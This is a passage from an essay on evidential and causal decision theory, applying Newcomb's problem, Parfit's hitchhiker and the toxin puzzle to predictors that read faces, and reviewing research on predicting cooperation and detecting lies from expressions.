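A measure called the AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stealer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen splitter, so guessing produces 0.5. The viewers scored 0.54, a small but statistically significant improvement over guessing. Another 159 people learned after each prediction what the contestant had done, but this did not make them more accurate.

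The result most directly relevant to affect readers comes from 240 people who watched the videos without sound. They could see the contestants' faces but predicted no better than chance, with 49.75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.49. People who could hear the contestants may have used their voices, which can carry involuntary signs, or their words, which speakers control, or both.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also trained a statistical model on 302 of the contestants and tested it on the other 128. It used the contestant's age, sex, words, and vocal pitch and loudness, the size of the prize, and facial measurements from a program called FaceReader. The model classified 65.6% of the test group correctly, with an AUC of 0.71. In that group 43% had stolen, so always predicting a split would have been right for 57%, or 11 fewer contestants than the model.

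The contestants who split and those who stole differed as follows, on average, in the full sample:

| Measure | Split | Stole |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age in years | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| Explicit, unconditional promises to split | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| How often the contestant looked left | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Happiness in the face (0 to 1) | 0.201 | 0.176 |
| Anger in the face (0 to 1) | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| Fear in the face (0 to 1) | 0.079 | 0.074 |
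| Image quality (0 to 1) | 0.789 | 0.812 |

Chance would not easily explain the differences in age, promises, leftward gaze and image quality, but it could explain each of the differences in facial emotion. The small difference in fear even goes against the usual expectation that liars are more afraid.

The model's predictions depended mostly on features other than affect. Prize size had the greatest influence, probably because larger prizes tempt more people to steal. Age also mattered, and image quality, as rated by FaceReader, had slightly more influence than age. A contestant's age would have been the same whether he was going to split or steal, and the image quality probably would have been too.

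Explicit promises may well depend on the decision, since someone who means to steal may prefer a vaguer statement. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite earlier work on the programme which found that contestants were more likely to steal if they had told lies they could later reinterpret as truths. But a contestant chooses his words, and one who knew how the model worked could make the promise even if he meant to steal. Sadness in the face and loudness of the voice, which also influenced the predictions, are closer to what an affect reader uses. Either could reflect a decision or just how somebody normally looks and talks. The accuracy of 65.6% is therefore evidence of a raw gap, only part of which involves involuntary signs.

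### Lie detection and microexpressions

Research on lie detection covers many more people. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, a gap of eight percentage points.

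The figure of 54% depends on how many of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, discusses the judges' bias towards belief and the common use of equal numbers of lies and truths in experiments. If 90% of the statements were true and the judges treated each kind as before, they would be right about 60% of the time but no better at telling lies from truths. The gap of eight points would not change, so it is a better measure of the judges' ability to detect lies than accuracy is.

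Lie-detection experiments can come closer to the decision gap than the games do. If an experimenter chooses at random who will lie, the liars and truth-tellers will have similar temperaments on average, so temperament cannot explain a difference between their faces. But a speaker told to lie already knows he is lying, whereas the hitchhiker must first predict his own choice. These experiments therefore test how beliefs affect expressions and how observers read them, but not how well people predict their own choices. Someone told to lie may also feel less guilt than someone who has decided to cheat a rescuer.

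According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo also looked for people who were exceptionally good at detecting lies. The best scores were about 75%, no higher than the top scores expected if that many people had all guessed, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. Nothing in these results suggests that a driver could reach the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

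The judges are only part of the problem, because they have few useful cues to look for. A large meta-analysis examined 158 possible cues to deception and found that most had no relation to lying and the rest were generally weak. Popular beliefs about which cues matter are also unreliable. For example, Levine (2018) notes that people across the world believe that liars avoid eye contact.

Some promising cues have also failed to predict choices in later work. DeSteno and colleagues found that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands or faces gave less to a partner afterwards. When a robot made these gestures, people expected less generosity from it. Manson and colleagues applied the original instructions for counting the gestures to their own videos and found that students who made the gestures more often were no more likely to defect.

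This evidence might not cover Ekman's microexpressions, because untrained people could easily miss such brief movements. FaceReader offers a rough check, because it scores each frame of a video for six emotions that Ekman described as universal. A flash of anger would raise a contestant's highest anger score much more than his average. Adding the highest and lowest scores to the averages did not improve the accuracy of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's main model. A simpler model did select the highest scores for anger and disgust, and it classified 68.8% of the test group correctly instead of 66.4%, a difference of three contestants out of 128. The AUC stayed at 0.70.

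This is weak evidence against microexpressions, because the experiment did not test for them. The programme's cameras often filmed contestants at an angle, and FaceReader could analyse only 56% of the frames for the average contestant. A brief movement could easily have occurred in the frames it could not analyse.

More generally, it is hard to infer an emotion from a facial movement. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance. But how people express an emotion varies considerably with culture, situation and the individual, and the same movement can accompany different emotions. A driver who correctly noticed a scowl would still not know whether the traveller was angry, in pain or thinking hard.

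The most favourable evidence for facial expression comes from Reed and colleagues' study. As Manson and colleagues summarise it, players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than players who showed contempt. This held whether or not the smile was a Duchenne smile, which also tightens the muscles around the eyes and which many researchers consider hard to fake. The finding suggests that faces can predict choices in this setting, but it does not suggest that the predictive expression is involuntary, because an ordinary smile is easy to produce on purpose. Friendly people may also both smile more and cooperate more, which could explain the link.

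### A design that could isolate the decision gap

An experimenter who wants to measure the decision gap has to vary the decision while keeping the person the same. Suppose each participant plays several one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different stranger, and talks to the stranger on camera before choosing. Before each conversation, a computer decides at random whether to offer her a bonus for cooperating, and tells only her. Observers who know nothing about the bonus then watch the videos without sound and say whether she looks trustworthy. The same person appears with and without the bonus, so her age, temperament and usual expression cannot account for any average difference in the observers' judgments.

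Incentives can change enough decisions for this to work. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff increased. Each participant played only once, so the experiment could not compare one person's behaviour under different payoffs.

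Suppose the bonus had the same effect, changing 37 decisions in every 100, and observers judged participants trustworthy in 54% of the videos with the bonus and 50% of those without it. If the bonus affected faces only through the decisions it changed, those decisions account for the whole four-point difference. Dividing 4 by 0.37 gives a decision gap of about 11 points. The calculation also assumes the bonus never made anyone defect who would otherwise have cooperated. The result applies only to people whose decisions the bonus changed, and their faces may be more or less expressive than those of people who would cooperate, or defect, with or without it.

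The prospect of a bonus might also change people's faces by cheering them up, whatever they intended to do. The experimenter could check this with rounds in which participants know that the computer will cooperate on their behalf, some with a bonus and some without. Any difference in their faces between the two kinds of round would come from the money and not from the decision, so the experimenter could subtract it from the main result.

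A change in the participant's face would show that it responded to the decision she expected to make, but she might still decide differently. This is a harder problem, and Yudkowsky's precommitment test shares it. The experimenter could measure how often this happens by asking participants to write down their forecasts in private before the conversation, then comparing the forecasts with their later choices. Asking might prompt people to decide earlier than they otherwise would, so the experimenter should not ask everyone.

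In a few more rounds, the experimenter could add or remove the bonus without warning after the conversation. This would change some decisions but not the facial expressions that came before them. If observers predicted choices well in the ordinary rounds but badly in these, they would have been detecting what participants expected to do, and their accuracy would depend on nothing changing those plans afterwards.

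None of the game experiments described here randomly varied the same person's incentives and then had observers judge that person's face. *Golden Balls* is a rough substitute, since the prize varied between episodes and contestants stole more often when it was larger. But the data include only one final per contestant, the prize depended on the earlier rounds rather than a random draw, and a large prize could make even an honest contestant nervous.

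## Conditioning on the choice in evidential decision theory

An agent who follows evidential decision theory does not need an experiment that isolates the decision gap. She uses the raw gap to judge how good the news of an act would be, unless she already knows something about herself that accounts for that gap.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a sum over the possible states of the world, S:

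V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(S & A)

P(S | A) is the probability of a state S given that the agent performs act A, and D(S & A) is how desirable it would be to perform A in that state. The value of an act, V(A), is the sum of P(S | A) × D(S & A) over all states, and the agent chooses the act with the highest V. In Huttegger's example, the closed box holds $1,000,000 with probability 9/10 if she takes it alone and 1/10 if she takes both boxes. Taking one box is then worth 9/10 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 9/10 × $1,000 + 1/10 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

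Suppose an affect reader replaces the predictor. He watches the agent's face while she hears the rules, puts the million in the closed box if she looks like the people who usually take one box, and leaves before she chooses. If she knows nothing else about herself, the difference between her probabilities for the million conditional on each choice is the raw gap. It doesn't matter to her whether that gap comes from self-forecasts, temperament or ways of reasoning, or whether her face would have looked different if she had been going to choose differently.

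*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) divides each state into facts that an act can influence and facts that it cannot. An EDT agent weights both kinds of fact by their probability given the act. By the time she chooses, she can no longer influence how she looked, but the probability she gives to having had an open expression still depends on whether she imagines taking one box or both.

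The philosopher David Lewis called this a "useless policy of managing the news", fit for an ostrich. *Egan and Agents*, a paper that proposes a revised form of EDT, illustrates the complaint with a case from Huw Price. A chocolate lover learns that the early stage of a migraine makes people eat chocolate and later causes the headache, but that chocolate itself is harmless. Under EDT he should abstain, because eating would be evidence of a migraine. But whether he is getting a migraine is already settled, so one of the two probabilities he compares is misleading. If a migraine is coming, the misleading one is the lower probability of a headache that he assigns to abstaining. If not, it is the higher probability that he assigns to eating.

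The paper remedies this by setting the two probabilities equal when the agent knows that the hidden fact is independent of both her choice and her way of deciding. A migraine clearly meets this condition, but a face that shows a self-forecast may not, because the forecast may depend on how she decides.

Standard EDT can also remedy this if the agent has more knowledge. The placid travellers look at ease 80% of the time, whatever they are going to do. A traveller who knows he is placid therefore assigns an 80% probability to having looked at ease, whether he imagines paying or refusing. His temperament screens off his choice from his appearance, so paying is no longer evidence that he looked at ease.

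### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a rational agent always has knowledge of this kind. His argument is called the tickle defense, after a case in which an agent feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Eells held that knowing her own beliefs and desires has the same effect.

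In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) states the argument using conditional probabilities. Let C be the hidden cause, such as the smoker's lesion, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. The lesion can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her certain beliefs and desires, such as a craving. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, those with the lesion are therefore no more likely to smoke: P(smoke | T & C) = P(smoke | T & not C).
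2. The agent notices her craving and everything else in T, so T is now certain for her. From where she stands, smoking and the lesion are independent.
3. Independence runs in both directions, so smoking no longer tells her anything about the lesion: P(C | smoke & T) = P(C | refrain & T).
4. Smoking goes with cancer only because of the lesion, so it no longer tells her anything about cancer either.

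The craving may be terrible news, but she has already had it and refraining would not change that, so she may as well enjoy the cigarette. *Timeless Decision Theory* has a similar example, in which one gene makes people both like grapes and burst into flames. Someone who notices that she wants grapes may as well eat them.

The same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Eells accepted this. Yudkowsky would have liked a defence that let the agent chew gum and still take one box. He saw that the agent could apply the argument only to the gum, but he wanted a reason for doing so, and the defence did not give one.

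The whole argument rests on its first step, that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists this among the key ideas of the defence. But a hidden cause might instead alter how she decides. Khan quotes Eells's answer that a rational agent will believe that her training and genetic make-up influence her rationality far more than the hidden cause does.

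That answer is less convincing for facial expressions. A man who treats every promise as a calculation may look shifty because he calculates, and he may also break more promises. If he knew all his desires but had never noticed this habit, he would still learn something from his choice about how he had looked. To learn nothing new from it, he would have to know how he reasons as well as what he wants.

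### Tentative decisions as evidence

People often cannot say what they want, or how much. Eells offered a further argument to cover such cases, which *Timeless Decision Theory* calls the meta-tickle defence. (Other writers use "metatickle" for the description of the agent's beliefs and desires.) An agent who cannot detect a craving by looking inward can still make a tentative decision and treat it as evidence. If she finds herself inclined to smoke, she probably has the craving, and so perhaps the lesion. She recalculates and may change her inclination, which gives her new evidence. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes the process as continuing until her probabilities, evaluations and inclinations all stop changing. Eells thought that by then her acts would give her no evidence about anything they did not cause.

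Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees the process will end. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a different problem, which Huttegger explains. Suppose the agent starts out quite unsure how many boxes she will take. Her choice would then be strong evidence about what the closed box contains, so taking one box looks better, and she becomes more confident that she will do so. As her confidence grows, she knows more about her own inclinations and has less to learn from the act. The difference between her probabilities for the million given each act shrinks until the two acts look equally good. She stays at that point, almost sure that she will take one box but unable to settle on it. If she had started out almost sure of taking both, she would have ended by taking both.

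Huttegger thinks she has no reason to stop deliberating when the two acts look equally good, because she can still have something to learn about herself. In his model she keeps examining her attitudes, the difference keeps shrinking, and from almost any starting point she becomes certain that she will take both boxes. Khan found that this repair does not extend to Death in Damascus, in which a woman must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, a reliable predictor, waits wherever he expects her to be. Each choice is evidence that the other would have saved her, and under a plausible version of Huttegger's model, her deliberation reaches no firm answer.

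Sobel grants Eells that the acts will lose their news value but argues that the agent may still choose badly. In his Popcorn Problem, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, when and only when there is some to buy, and that he will go to the lobby only if the flash has influenced him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. If he follows EDT, he becomes inclined to go, takes the inclination as a sign that there is popcorn, and grows surer each time he recalculates. In the end he learns nothing more from his choice, because he has already convinced himself that there is popcorn, despite having had good reason to think there was none. At least one defender of EDT denies that this is a counterexample.

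A traveller who could not feel his own face might do the same. By leaning towards the act that open-faced people perform, he could persuade himself that he had looked open. In the box game this would make little difference, because the extra thousand is worth having however he looked. It could hurt him when the best act depends on how he looked, as when he must decide whether to wait for the driver or start walking.

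Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed a simpler rule that doesn't require the agent to feel or revise anything. She should choose only an act that would still look best on the supposition that she had finally decided on it. If she supposes that she has decided to take one box, then actually taking one or both tells her nothing further about her face, and taking both looks better by a thousand dollars. So only taking both boxes passes the test. Sobel shows that under this rule the man in the cinema also goes out for popcorn, and by 1983 Jeffrey had given up on the rule as a general solution.

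### What a person can feel

When the predictor is an affect reader, the tickle can be a real sensation. A person who blushes can often feel the heat in her cheeks, and a person whose heart is racing usually knows it. Being simulated produces no such sensation, and to work out what the simulation showed, a person would need to know her own beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning about as well as the predictor does. She could work out what an affect reader saw just by knowing how she looked, which she could check in a mirror.

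Let F be what she felt while the reader was watching, and let M be the closed box's containing the million. Suppose the reader goes only by the redness of her face, and she can feel exactly how red it is. Then

P(M | one box & F) = P(M | both & F) = P(M | F),

and the felt state fully screens off the reader's response. If we write m for this probability, one box is worth $1,000,000 × m and both are worth $1,000,000 × m + $1,000. She takes both boxes whether her face felt cool, so that m is high, or burning, so that m is low.

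She doesn't need to know whether she blushed from guilt about her plans, fear or a lifelong tendency. The reader saw only the redness, so once she knows about it, learning its cause gives her no more evidence about the box. This makes the defence much less demanding than Eells's original, in which the agent has to know everything in her mind that bears on the choice.

Chance differences in how the blush appears do no harm either. Bad light may hide it, but bad light is no more common for people who take both boxes. The screening fails only if the reader also responds to something that she cannot feel and that still goes with her choice. Let U be such a sign, perhaps a flicker at the corner of the mouth. If the choice bears on the reader's response only through F and U, then

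P(M | one box & F) − P(M | both & F) = [P(M | F & U) − P(M | F & not U)] × [P(U | one box & F) − P(U | both & F)].

The first bracket is how much the reader's response depends on the flicker among people who felt as the agent did. The second is how much more often the flicker appears in those of them who take one box than in those who take two. If either is zero, the felt state screens off the response from her choice. If both are nonzero, it does so only partly, and her choice still gives her some evidence about the response. Whether that evidence is enough for her to take one box depends on the stakes.

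Real faces and voices probably contain both sorts of sign. A contestant on *Golden Balls* could easily notice that he was talking loudly. Contestants who stole also looked left more often than those who split, and hardly anyone would know that about himself. A microexpression may end before the person making it notices it. A person may also know only part of a sign she can feel, since two people may both feel warm while one is pink and the other scarlet. The exact shade then corresponds to U.

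She can also close some of the remaining gap by knowing her own desires. Suppose a warm temperament produces the flicker and also makes people content with one box. If the temperament affects her choice only through desires she has noticed, then knowing those desires makes the second bracket zero, even though she never felt the flicker. The gap remains only if something shows in her face without her feeling it and also affects her choice without acting through any belief or desire she knows about.

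### Before the reading, after it, and in town

All of this applies to an agent who chooses after the reader has looked and before she knows how he responded. An agent who can bind herself beforehand has not yet had a feeling that could screen anything off. Under EDT, she has two reasons to bind herself to one box. The resolution may change her forecast and, through it, her face, which a causal decision theorist also accepts as a reason. It may also be a sign that she is the sort of person who would look right to the reader even without it. If she doesn't know her own temperament, this second reason could lead her to pay for a resolution that would not change her face.

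If the screening is complete, she will take both boxes once she has felt her face. If she foresaw this and her face showed it, the affect reader has already left the closed box empty. She may therefore wish she could stay ignorant of what her face shows. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar case, Optional Newcomb, in which experimenters will reveal what is in the closed box before the agent chooses unless she pays them $1. She knows that she will take both boxes if she sees the contents, whatever they are, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. Under EDT she pays the dollar. Before an affect reader arrived, an agent like her might pay for an injection to numb her cheeks, if she expected the usual correlation between faces and choices to hold among people who had had the injection.

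The hitchhiker in town is in the position of somebody who has seen inside the box. He knows that the driver rescued him, so the probability of rescue is 1 whether he pays or refuses. With the price that Yudkowsky and Soares set, and counting from the moment he is safe,

V(pay) = 1 × (−$1,000) = −$1,000, and V(refuse) = 1 × $0 = $0.

He refuses. Paying might still be evidence that he had looked honest in the desert, but his face matters to him only because of the rescue, and he already has that. It makes no difference how well he could feel his own expression, or whether the driver read his face or simulated his mind. (Under functional decision theory, an agent who has felt his own reaction has a further question to ask, which is whether the reaction depended on what his decision procedure would conclude.)

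Whether a traveller who will refuse to pay gets a lift depends on what caused his expression. A traveller who follows EDT and knows himself well foresees in the desert that he will keep the money. If his face shows that forecast, the driver leaves him there. If the driver responds only to a placid temperament, a placid traveller gets his lift and keeps his thousand dollars. A traveller who sincerely expected to pay, and had never thought through what he would do in town, also gets the lift and keeps the money.

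The traveller would do better if he could choose sooner. Suppose the driver has read his face and decided but not yet announced his answer, and the traveller can seal a binding payment order in an envelope while he waits. If the traveller could not feel how he looked, signing would be welcome evidence that he had looked honest, and under EDT he might well sign, though he would refuse to pay the same sum an hour later in town.

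### How much should self-knowledge matter?

In a hypothetical case, twin sisters with the same temperament and plans play the box game with the same affect reader, and both turn slightly pink. One of them cannot feel her cheeks because of a dentist's injection. Under EDT, the sister who can feel her cheeks takes both boxes and her numb twin takes one, although the reader saw the same face twice and treated them alike. It seems odd that the injection should change which choice EDT recommends.

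Lewis made the general point against Eells that a theory of choice should serve even people who cannot quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are, or whose choices have other influences. He accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. Sobel quotes Eells himself as saying that a decision theory ought to work for "less sophisticated agents".

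An evidentialist can reply that people with different evidence often ought to choose differently. If one of two gamblers has seen a horse limping, only the other should bet on it. The numb sister knows less than her twin, and she would learn something from her choice that her twin already knows. A causal decision theorist will answer that the limp changes the bet's expected winnings, whereas a blush lowers the chance of the million equally for both acts and leaves the second box worth the same extra thousand. The two sides disagree about whether information like the blush should ever change a choice. The twins' case doesn't settle this, because anyone who thinks the numb sister should take one box will see nothing wrong with her answer.

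Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case that is harder for the evidentialist to accept. Kidnappers have tossed a coin to decide whether to free a prisoner or torture him. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red 90% of the time if he faces torture and 10% of the time if he doesn't. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. They erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time. If he refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the red light he sees may be rigged, so the chance is between 50% and 90%. Under EDT he pays, although paying doesn't help him and only makes his evidence less reliable. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation relies on a disputed view of how to reason without knowing which round it is.

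Huttegger replies to Lewis that every theory of choice is demanding to use. A causal decision theorist has to identify all the relevant causal relationships, which may be as hard as knowing her own desires. He thinks we should compare the theories as an ideal agent would apply them and treat the limits of real people as a separate matter. He also thinks something is already wrong with an agent whose beliefs and desires fail to screen off her acts. She believes hidden factors help determine what she does, so she does not expect to act purely on her own reasons. Following causal decision theory would not fix this, though she could still reach an answer.

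This is a good defence of EDT as an ideal, and affect readers make the ideal easier to approach, since knowing one's own face takes less insight than knowing one's whole mind. The defence helps the man in the desert less, because he has no mirror and his heart would be pounding from thirst and fear whatever he intended. If he had to choose before learning the driver's answer, his choice under EDT could depend on whether he happened to notice that his cheeks were hot.

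## Holding the face fixed in causal decision theory

Under causal decision theory, it makes no difference whether the man in the desert notices that his cheeks are hot. Nothing he does now can change how he looked a minute ago, so he imagines the same face and the same response from the driver for every act. In the box game, the twin who cannot feel her cheeks takes both boxes, as her sister does.

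### Intervening on the act

Causal decision theorists often explain this with a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The hitchhiker's diagram starts with his tendency to pay or refuse. One chain runs from this tendency through his prediction of what he will do, his feeling and his expression to the driver's response and the rescue. Another arrow runs from the tendency to what he does at the cash machine. His expression and his act are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other.

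To work out what paying would achieve, a causal decision theorist imagines an intervention that sets the act to "pay", cuts every arrow leading into the act, and leaves everything upstream as it was. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations, each of which gives a variable's value in terms of its causes. An intervention deletes the equation for the act and puts the chosen value into all the others. The act does not appear in the equation for the traveller's expression, so switching the act from "refuse" to "pay" changes only his money and leaves his expression the same.

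Paying the $1,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares set as the price gains a causal agent nothing, so he refuses. An evidential agent in town also refuses, but only because he already knows that the driver rescued him. A causal agent would decline to sign the sealed payment order even if it were offered before the driver announced his answer, because the driver would already have made up his mind.

In principle, an experiment could measure the effect that a causal agent cares about. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests finding people similar to oneself who face the same problem, assigning their acts at random and recording what they receive. The experimenter has to be an outsider whose assignments the predictor could not have foreseen. In the hitchhiker problem, the experimenter could wait at the cash machine and toss a coin to decide whether each traveller pays.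 On average, those told to pay would have looked the same in the desert as those told to refuse, even if payers and refusers look very different when travellers choose for themselves. An experiment that offered people a bonus before anyone saw their faces would measure something else, because the bonus could change what they expected to do when they were observed.

The traveller's choice comes from his tendencies, so cutting the arrows may seem artificial. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the usual justification. When we imagine that somebody had acted differently, we imagine a world just like ours until the act, or until shortly before it. If the past and the laws of nature settle everything, that world must break those laws slightly, in what philosophers call a small miracle. Perhaps a few neurons fire differently as the traveller reaches for his card, while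 the night in the desert stays exactly as it was.

Kment thinks that holding the past fixed in this way sometimes gives the wrong answer. In a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, someone is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down. If yesterday's state of the universe and the laws guaranteed that she would keep it down, raising it wins $10 and keeping it down wins $1. If they did not, raising it loses $1 and keeping it down loses $10. She cannot influence yesterday's state or the laws, and raising her arm is $9 better either way, so a causal agent raises it. But given what she believes, she is certain to lose $1 if she raises her arm and to win $1 if she keeps it down.

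Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down. He proposes that an agent evaluate each option twice, using evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and causal decision theory on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. This compromise makes no difference to the hitchhiker in town, who refuses under both theories. It could matter to someone who must choose before learning how an affect reader responded. If she were certain that the past had determined her choice, the raw gap would count again, unless she had felt her own face.

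### Moving the decision to the desert

Suppose instead that the traveller chooses as the headlights approach, by resolving to pay or resolving not to. In the new diagram, a chain of arrows runs from the resolve to his self-forecast, then to his face, the driver's response and the rescue. Another arrow runs from the resolve to what he does in town. Intervening on the resolve cuts the arrows into it and lets everything downstream change, including his expression.

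Assume that a traveller who resolves to pay always does so, and that the driver rescues 99% of those who resolve to pay and 1% of those who resolve to refuse. If death is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, resolving to pay has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and resolving to refuse has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Ordinary causal reasoning therefore favours resolving to pay.

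The calculation applies to the average traveller, and a man with an unusually blank face might gain nothing from his resolve. Sjölander points out that the standard formulas for causal decision theory use the average effect of an act across a population. He proposes a "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises what he expects the act to do in his own case. Under it, a man who blushes easily would have a strong reason to resolve, and a man whose face never changes would have none, even if they had the same plans.

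So the same man, following the same theory, resolves to pay in the desert and refuses in town. This is consistent, because his resolve could still affect the driver and his later act cannot. But the result depends heavily on when we say he decides. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem only if the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. Neal dismisses a proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, because less than half a second between prediction and choice leaves no time to deliberate.

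The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that the agent has really decided before the prediction, even if she has never considered the question, because thinking about it later only reveals a view she already held. Neal also rejects this position, saying it conflicts with the common-sense idea that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. Spohn's position is even harder to apply to an affect reader. Even if the traveller had always held a view about paying his debts, it would matter to the driver only if it showed, and a view he had not yet consulted might have no effect on his face.

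An agent's choice could cause the prediction if the predictor works by simulating her. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the agent's thoughts. If functionalism is right that a mind is whatever carries out the right processes, the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that she was not the real one. An agent facing the choice might therefore be the simulation, whose choice leads the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory would favour taking one box. A hitchhiker at the cash machine could reason in the same way if the driver had simulated him, since paying might be what gets him out of the desert. He cannot reason this way if the driver only looked at his face. He did imagine the cash machine when he formed his self-forecast, but a passing thought is hardly detailed enough to be mistaken for being there.

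### Resolving to do what one will not want to do

Resolving to pay is useful only if the traveller can do it, and Parfit thought his traveller could not. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire offers someone $1 million to intend to drink a toxin that causes a day of severe pain but no lasting harm. The money will be in the person's account hours before the time comes to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) quotes Kavka's further conditions, which rule out outside incentives and hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

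Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that nobody who understands the offer can win the money. By tomorrow afternoon, the person will either have the million or not, and drinking will not change which. She will then have no good reason to drink and, because of the pain, a good reason not to. She can see this tonight. But nobody can intend to do something she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason to avoid. So she cannot form the intention, however much she wants the money.

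The hitchhiker faces the same obstacle, with paying at the cash machine in place of drinking the toxin. According to Fumagalli, philosophers who deny that such intentions can be rational commonly assume that a rational agent always maximises what she can still get. A causal agent does this once she is in town.

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this assumption. He thought people should compare whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day of pain, which is better than neither intending nor drinking. The obvious objection is that intending to drink and then changing one's mind would be better still. As Levy explains, Gauthier replied that nobody can plan to do this. Someone may happen to change her mind after forming the intention, but if she secretly expects to change it, she does not intend to drink and so never gets the money.

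Gauthier then proposes that an agent should reconsider a plan only if she now expects to do worse by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. He applies the same approach to assurances, such as a promise to repay somebody's help. The hitchhiker's promise easily passes this test, because being at home and $1,000 poorer is far better than dying in the desert. If he learned in town that a rescue party had been a minute behind the driver, the test would allow him to reconsider, because he would have survived without promising anything.

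The result is different for threats. Suppose the traveller had threatened to smash the driver's windscreen unless he got a lift, and the driver had refused anyway. Smashing it would leave the traveller stranded with a cut hand, worse off than if he had made no threat, so he may drop the threat.

Levy accepts that the intention to drink is rational but denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with the outcome of the alternative plan. Levy argues that we should judge the act of drinking by the same standard, comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and drinking brings only pain. A rational plan can therefore contain an irrational act. Believing otherwise might help the agent, since it would let her form the intention and win the money, but that would not make the belief true.

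I find nothing in Gauthier's test that answers this directly.

It assumes that a person should judge an act by the plan it belongs to, which is the point in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that a sensible theory should help people resist ordinary temptation, but not that it should lead anyone to drink the toxin. Michael Bratman defends sticking to plans partly on the ground that people regret abandoning them. That explains why someone saving for retirement should keep saving, but it gives a perfectly selfish traveller little reason to keep to his plan, since he would be safe at home with his $1,000 and regret nothing.

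In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier also described people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. He compared someone who always pursues his own advantage with someone who cooperates with those he expects to cooperate in return. The first would do better by exploiting the cooperator if nobody could tell them apart, but if others can tell them apart well enough, the cooperator gets opportunities that the first doesn't. A causal decision theorist can accept this as a reason to acquire the cooperative disposition, but she rejects Gauthier's conclusion that the acts it leads to are also rational.

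The problem remains when the observer is less reliable. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) gives the billionaire a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of current methods, such as polygraphs and brain imaging, at 70% to 80%. At 75%, someone who says she will drink has a 75% chance of winning if she means it and a 25% chance if she doesn't, so a sincere intention is worth an extra $500,000 on average. Drinking the toxin the next day still earns her nothing. Wapner concludes that his model recommends an irrational act and is therefore useless to a rational player.

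People who are not perfectly rational may find it easier to form the intention to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone might half believe she would be jinxed if she took the money and didn't drink. She could then be quite confident that she would drink, and so could sincerely intend to.

### A shy candidate at a job interview

Following through can be difficult even when the penalty is small. Soares describes a job candidate who will be hired if he comes across as confident before the interview begins. Being hired is worth $100,000 to him. During the interview, he can act boldly or timidly. If he came across as shy and then acts timidly, he doesn't get the job. If he instead acts boldly, the interviewers laugh at him, which is as bad as losing $10.

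| Demeanour beforehand | Acts boldly | Acts timidly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confident | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Shy | −$10 | $0 |

Once the interview has started, the candidate can argue that timidity is the safer choice. If he came across as confident, he will get the job whatever he does. If he came across as shy, acting timidly saves him from ridicule. Because timidity is never worse and sometimes better, his reasoning is a form of the dominance argument for taking both boxes.

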